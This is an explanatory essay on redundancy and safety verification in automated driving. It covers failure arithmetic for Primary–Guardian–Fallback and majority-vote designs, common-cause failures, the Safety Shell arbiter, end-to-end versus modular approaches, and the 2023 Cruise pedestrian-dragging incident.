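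A majority vote works for yes-or-no questions, such as whether to brake hard, but not for the position of a lane, where three systems may give three different answers. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, propose the Primary–Guardian–Fallback rule for such cases. The Primary predicts where the lane is, the Guardian checks whether that prediction is valid, and the Fallback makes its own prediction. The car uses the Primary's prediction if the Guardian accepts it, and the Fallback's otherwise.

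| Primary | Guardian | Answer used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right, so it accepts | Primary's | Correct |
| Right | Wrong, so it rejects | Fallback's | Correct only if the Fallback is right |
| Wrong | Right, so it rejects | Fallback's | Correct only if the Fallback is right |
| Wrong | Wrong, so it accepts | Primary's | Wrong, whatever the Fallback predicts |

With independent failures, the last three rows give

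P(wrong) = pP × pG + [pP × (1 − pG) + (1 − pP) × pG] × pF

If all three probabilities equal ε, this comes to 3ε² − 2ε³, the same as for a majority vote, because both arrangements fail when at least two of the three systems fail. If each system fails once in 1,000 hours, as in Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz's example, the combination fails in about 3 hours in a million.

Their theorem assumes independence. Suppose instead that some of each system's failures have a cause that defeats all three, while each still fails once in 1,000 hours overall:

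| Share of failures with a common cause | Failures of the combination per million hours |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| 1% | 13 |
| 10% | 102 |
| All | 1,000 |

A cause that defeats only two of the systems is as harmful as one that defeats all three, because two failures are enough for the whole design to fail. A Guardian that uses the Primary's camera is therefore a poor choice, even if the Fallback has its own sensors.

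If the Guardian wrongly rejects 1 good answer in 100, while the other error rates stay at 1 in 1,000 and all errors are independent, the total also rises, from 3 to 12 failures per million hours. This is because the car uses the Fallback far more often, so the Fallback's own mistakes cause more failures.

The rule also belongs among layered designs, because its low failure rate depends on the Primary being right nearly all the time. If an analyst gave the Primary no credit and set pP to 1, the combination would fail about 2 times in 1,000, which is worse than any one of its parts.

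BMW has disclosed a related rule for its Personal Pilot L3, which drives on its own but can ask the driver to take over. The main channel uses all the sensors together. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explains that each sensor channel also supplies a separate safety constraint, and that the car switches to a fallback trajectory if its current state violates two or more of these constraints. A single false detection therefore does not cause an emergency stop. The paper also concludes that this redundancy does not lower the integrity level required for each channel.

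### Checking the redundancy arithmetic

Mobileye states that the chance of missing a critical object is the product of the chances that each subsystem misses it. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) gives the example of two independent sensing systems that each fail once in 10,000 hours. Together they would fail once in 100 million hours, which beats a goal of once in 10 million hours. The paper calls this 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but its own estimate of one injury accident per 50,000 hours of human driving gives a factor of 2,000.

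That slip makes little difference to the argument, but the choice of an hour as the unit does. If each system fails in 1 minute out of 600,000, which is the same rate, the product is 1 minute in 360 billion, or once in 6 billion hours, a sixty-fold improvement with no change to the car. The actual overlap rate depends on how long failures last. For two independent systems, it is about 2 × (failure rate)² × duration. One-second glitches would overlap about once in 180 billion hours. Failures that each lasted ten hours, such as unnoticed dirt on a sensor, would overlap once in 5 million hours and miss the goal.

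Shared causes of failure are a bigger threat. If 1% of each system's failures also make the other fail, the car loses both once in a million hours, which is ten times too often. To meet the goal, fewer than about 1 in 1,000 failures can be shared.

To show this by driving with 95% confidence, engineers would have to observe about 3,000 failures of one system, none of them shared. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that would take 30 million hours on the road, as long as it would take to demonstrate the 10-million-hour goal directly. Mobileye claims that testing the systems separately can reduce validation from millions of hours to tens of thousands. That is plausible for each system alone, since 30,000 hours without a failure would support a rate of one failure per 10,000 hours. But separate tests do not show that the systems fail independently, which must be true to multiply their failure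 rates.

Mobileye has a better argument for independence than a company that asks two teams to write the same program. Low sun can blind a camera but doesn't affect radar. However, a child hidden behind a parked van is hard for every sensor on the car to detect, and the two systems may also share power, computers or mistaken assumptions about what counts as an obstacle. Physical reasoning and deliberate tests in bad conditions can reduce the uncertainty, but measurements of how often both systems fail together would be better. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz compare Waymo, Tesla and Mobileye in their slides, and put a question mark under mean time between failures for all three.

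### The Safety Shell: several complete drivers

Most of these designs switch to something simpler when the main planner looks wrong. Hanselaar and colleagues wanted to avoid abandoning the journey each time this happens. They call the car's ability to continue under automatic control its *availability*. They were mainly concerned with limitations in working software. In the test-drive data they cite, such limitations caused 69% of the disengagements of automated driving, and faults caused 14%.

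They first compared existing arrangements:

| Arrangement | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier uses the planner's model of the surroundings | Simple, and catches planning mistakes | Cannot detect an object missing from that model |
| The verifier has its own model | Can also catch perception mistakes | A false detection triggers a crude fallback |
| The verifier also compares the two models | Can notice a problem before it becomes dangerous | Stops the car for many harmless differences |
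| The planner uses only space that both models mark as free, as Mehmed and colleagues proposed | Fewer needless stops | More cautious driving |
| Two separate safety models, each checked against Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | More chances to detect a missed object | Responds only by braking or limited steering |

The Safety Shell instead runs two or more complete driving systems, each with its own perception and planner. An arbiter tests every proposed trajectory against every system's model of the surroundings, so three systems require nine tests. For each one, it estimates the probability and severity of a collision or other harmful event over the next few seconds. It then follows three rules:

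1. Use the most preferred system whose trajectory is safe, but do not switch too often for comfort alone.
2. If the current system is heading for danger, switch to a safe alternative that can continue the journey.
3. If danger is imminent and no alternative is safe, use an emergency trajectory.

The second rule becomes less selective as danger approaches. Every system has a preference score, and the current one also has a safety score that falls as the predicted danger gets closer. The arbiter may switch to a safe alternative only if the alternative's preference score is at least as high as the current system's safety score. Suppose a second driving system has a preference score of 3 and a third, which only pulls over, has a score of 1. While the current system's safety score is 4, the arbiter waits, which gives that system time to correct itself. When the safety score falls to 3, the second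 system may take over. The third may take over only when the safety score falls to 1 and the second has no safe path either. A false detection that disappears after a moment therefore causes no switch.

In numerical simulations, Hanselaar and colleagues found the Safety Shell at least as safe as the alternatives and more available, which is useful because safety and availability usually conflict. However, the designers ran the simulations themselves, and the simulations only compare designs, so they don't give an accident rate for a real car. The Safety Shell also costs more because it needs several systems that can each drive. It depends even more on the arbiter than NVIDIA's arrangement does, although testing each path against all the models gives the arbiter better information than one stack's confidence in its own output.

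### The case for relying on one network

Tesla and the British company Wayve put most of their effort into a single network that maps sensor data to driving. They argue mainly that engineers cannot write down what good driving is. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company gave up its modular system, although it was easier to debug, because "codifying human values was really difficult". A rule can set a minimum distance from pedestrians, but a good driver leaves more room for a child chasing a ball than for an adult waiting at a crossing. Passing a fixed list of objects between modules may discard the details that distinguish these cases. Wayve also argues that one network adapts more easily to new cities. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that both companies expect simple designs with more data and computing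 power to win, as they have elsewhere in AI.

This argument is about safety as well as convenience. Every hand-written check can be wrong, and a check that overrides a better driver causes harm. If networks keep improving, a fixed verifier will eventually intervene wrongly more often than it intervenes usefully.

Recent demonstrations give the argument some support. At the September 2026 event that Nikkei Business covered, the Japanese company Turing showed a minivan driving in Tokyo without intervention and on snowy roads in Nagano. A single network, using seven cameras, handled everything from images to control, and Turing had not trained it specially for those places. NVIDIA's statement that its car usually selects the network's path also gives the argument some support.

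But demonstrations don't establish accident rates. Turing also develops and tests more than 200 models a month, so any figure for a verifier's coverage would soon be out of date. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that purely end-to-end systems don't meet the company's safety standard when it runs them across a fleet as large as its own. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* notes that the standards Waymo wants would favour Waymo, and that faster progress in AI could still prove the company wrong.

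Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz make two technical objections. The first is that a network trained to imitate people learns what is common, even when it is incorrect, such as rolling slowly through a stop sign. Training with rewards can correct this, as they acknowledge for language models. The second is that a single network can be very slow to learn to use a difficult sensor. In a simple mathematical example, two sensors are easy to learn from and the third is hard, and each is wrong with probability ε. Training a network for each sensor and taking a majority vote gives an error of order ε². A single network trained on all three soon learns to use the easy pair, which leaves an error of about ε. The hard sensor would help mainly when the easy two disagree, which is so rare that learning to use it takes about 1/ε times as long, or a thousand times as long if ε is 1 in 1,000. Developers could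 avoid this problem by giving each sensor its own training goal, so the example counts against a naive method more than against all end-to-end training.

The two camps are also more alike than they appear in their publicity. Waymo trains its modules together, end to end, and Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", though Understanding AI found no details of how it works. At the same Japanese event, a PwC consultant described hybrids of rules and end-to-end AI as the mainstream approach to development.

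General Motors has chosen such a hybrid. Agarwal (2026), in *Compound AI*, describes a shared network that produces readable outputs, such as a map and the tracks of other vehicles, alongside its internal signals. A trajectory generator uses both, and guardrails then check the trajectory against physics, drivable space and safety margins. Agarwal argues that adding guardrails to a pure end-to-end network improves safety but leaves the network hard to inspect and validate. The readable outputs should make both tasks easier. But the guardrails can use the same outputs as the trajectory generator, so they are not independent of it, and both may miss the same cyclist, as in SafetyNet.

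### When the fallback has to drive

After any of these designs rejects a plan, the fallback may have to keep driving, at least until the car reaches the hard shoulder or clears a railway crossing, which Hanselaar and colleagues give as another unsafe place to stop.

The fallback also has to be ready when a failure occurs. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) compares designs that run a simpler safety path all the time with designs that start the fallback only after a failure. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 30 metres during each second of delay. A fallback that runs continuously avoids most of this delay, but it needs its own perception and planning, so it can make perception errors too.

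On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software detected the collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact. The taxi was programmed to pull out of traffic after a side impact, so it set off again with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, before stopping again.

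Pulling over is often the right response, because a stationary car can cause a second crash. Here the taxi was already in a safe state, and the fallback took it out of it. An ordinary verifier might well have approved the manoeuvre, since the road ahead was clear and the person in danger was under the car. A second checker for the fallback path, as in the design by Koopman and colleagues, would help only if its model of the scene included her.

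In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed how they responded after a collision, so that a car would stay still in a case like this one. But a taxi that stays still after every minor bump will sometimes block a fast road or an ambulance. Designers have to decide what evidence is enough for the car to move again, and a remote operator may be better than software at recognising that someone is under the car.

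A better verifier does not remove this risk. Suppose it rejects one plan every 1,000 miles, rightly or wrongly, and the fallback injures someone in 1 of every 10,000 uses. The fallback would then cause one injury per 10 million miles, or 20 in 200 million miles, even if the verifier never missed a hazardous plan.
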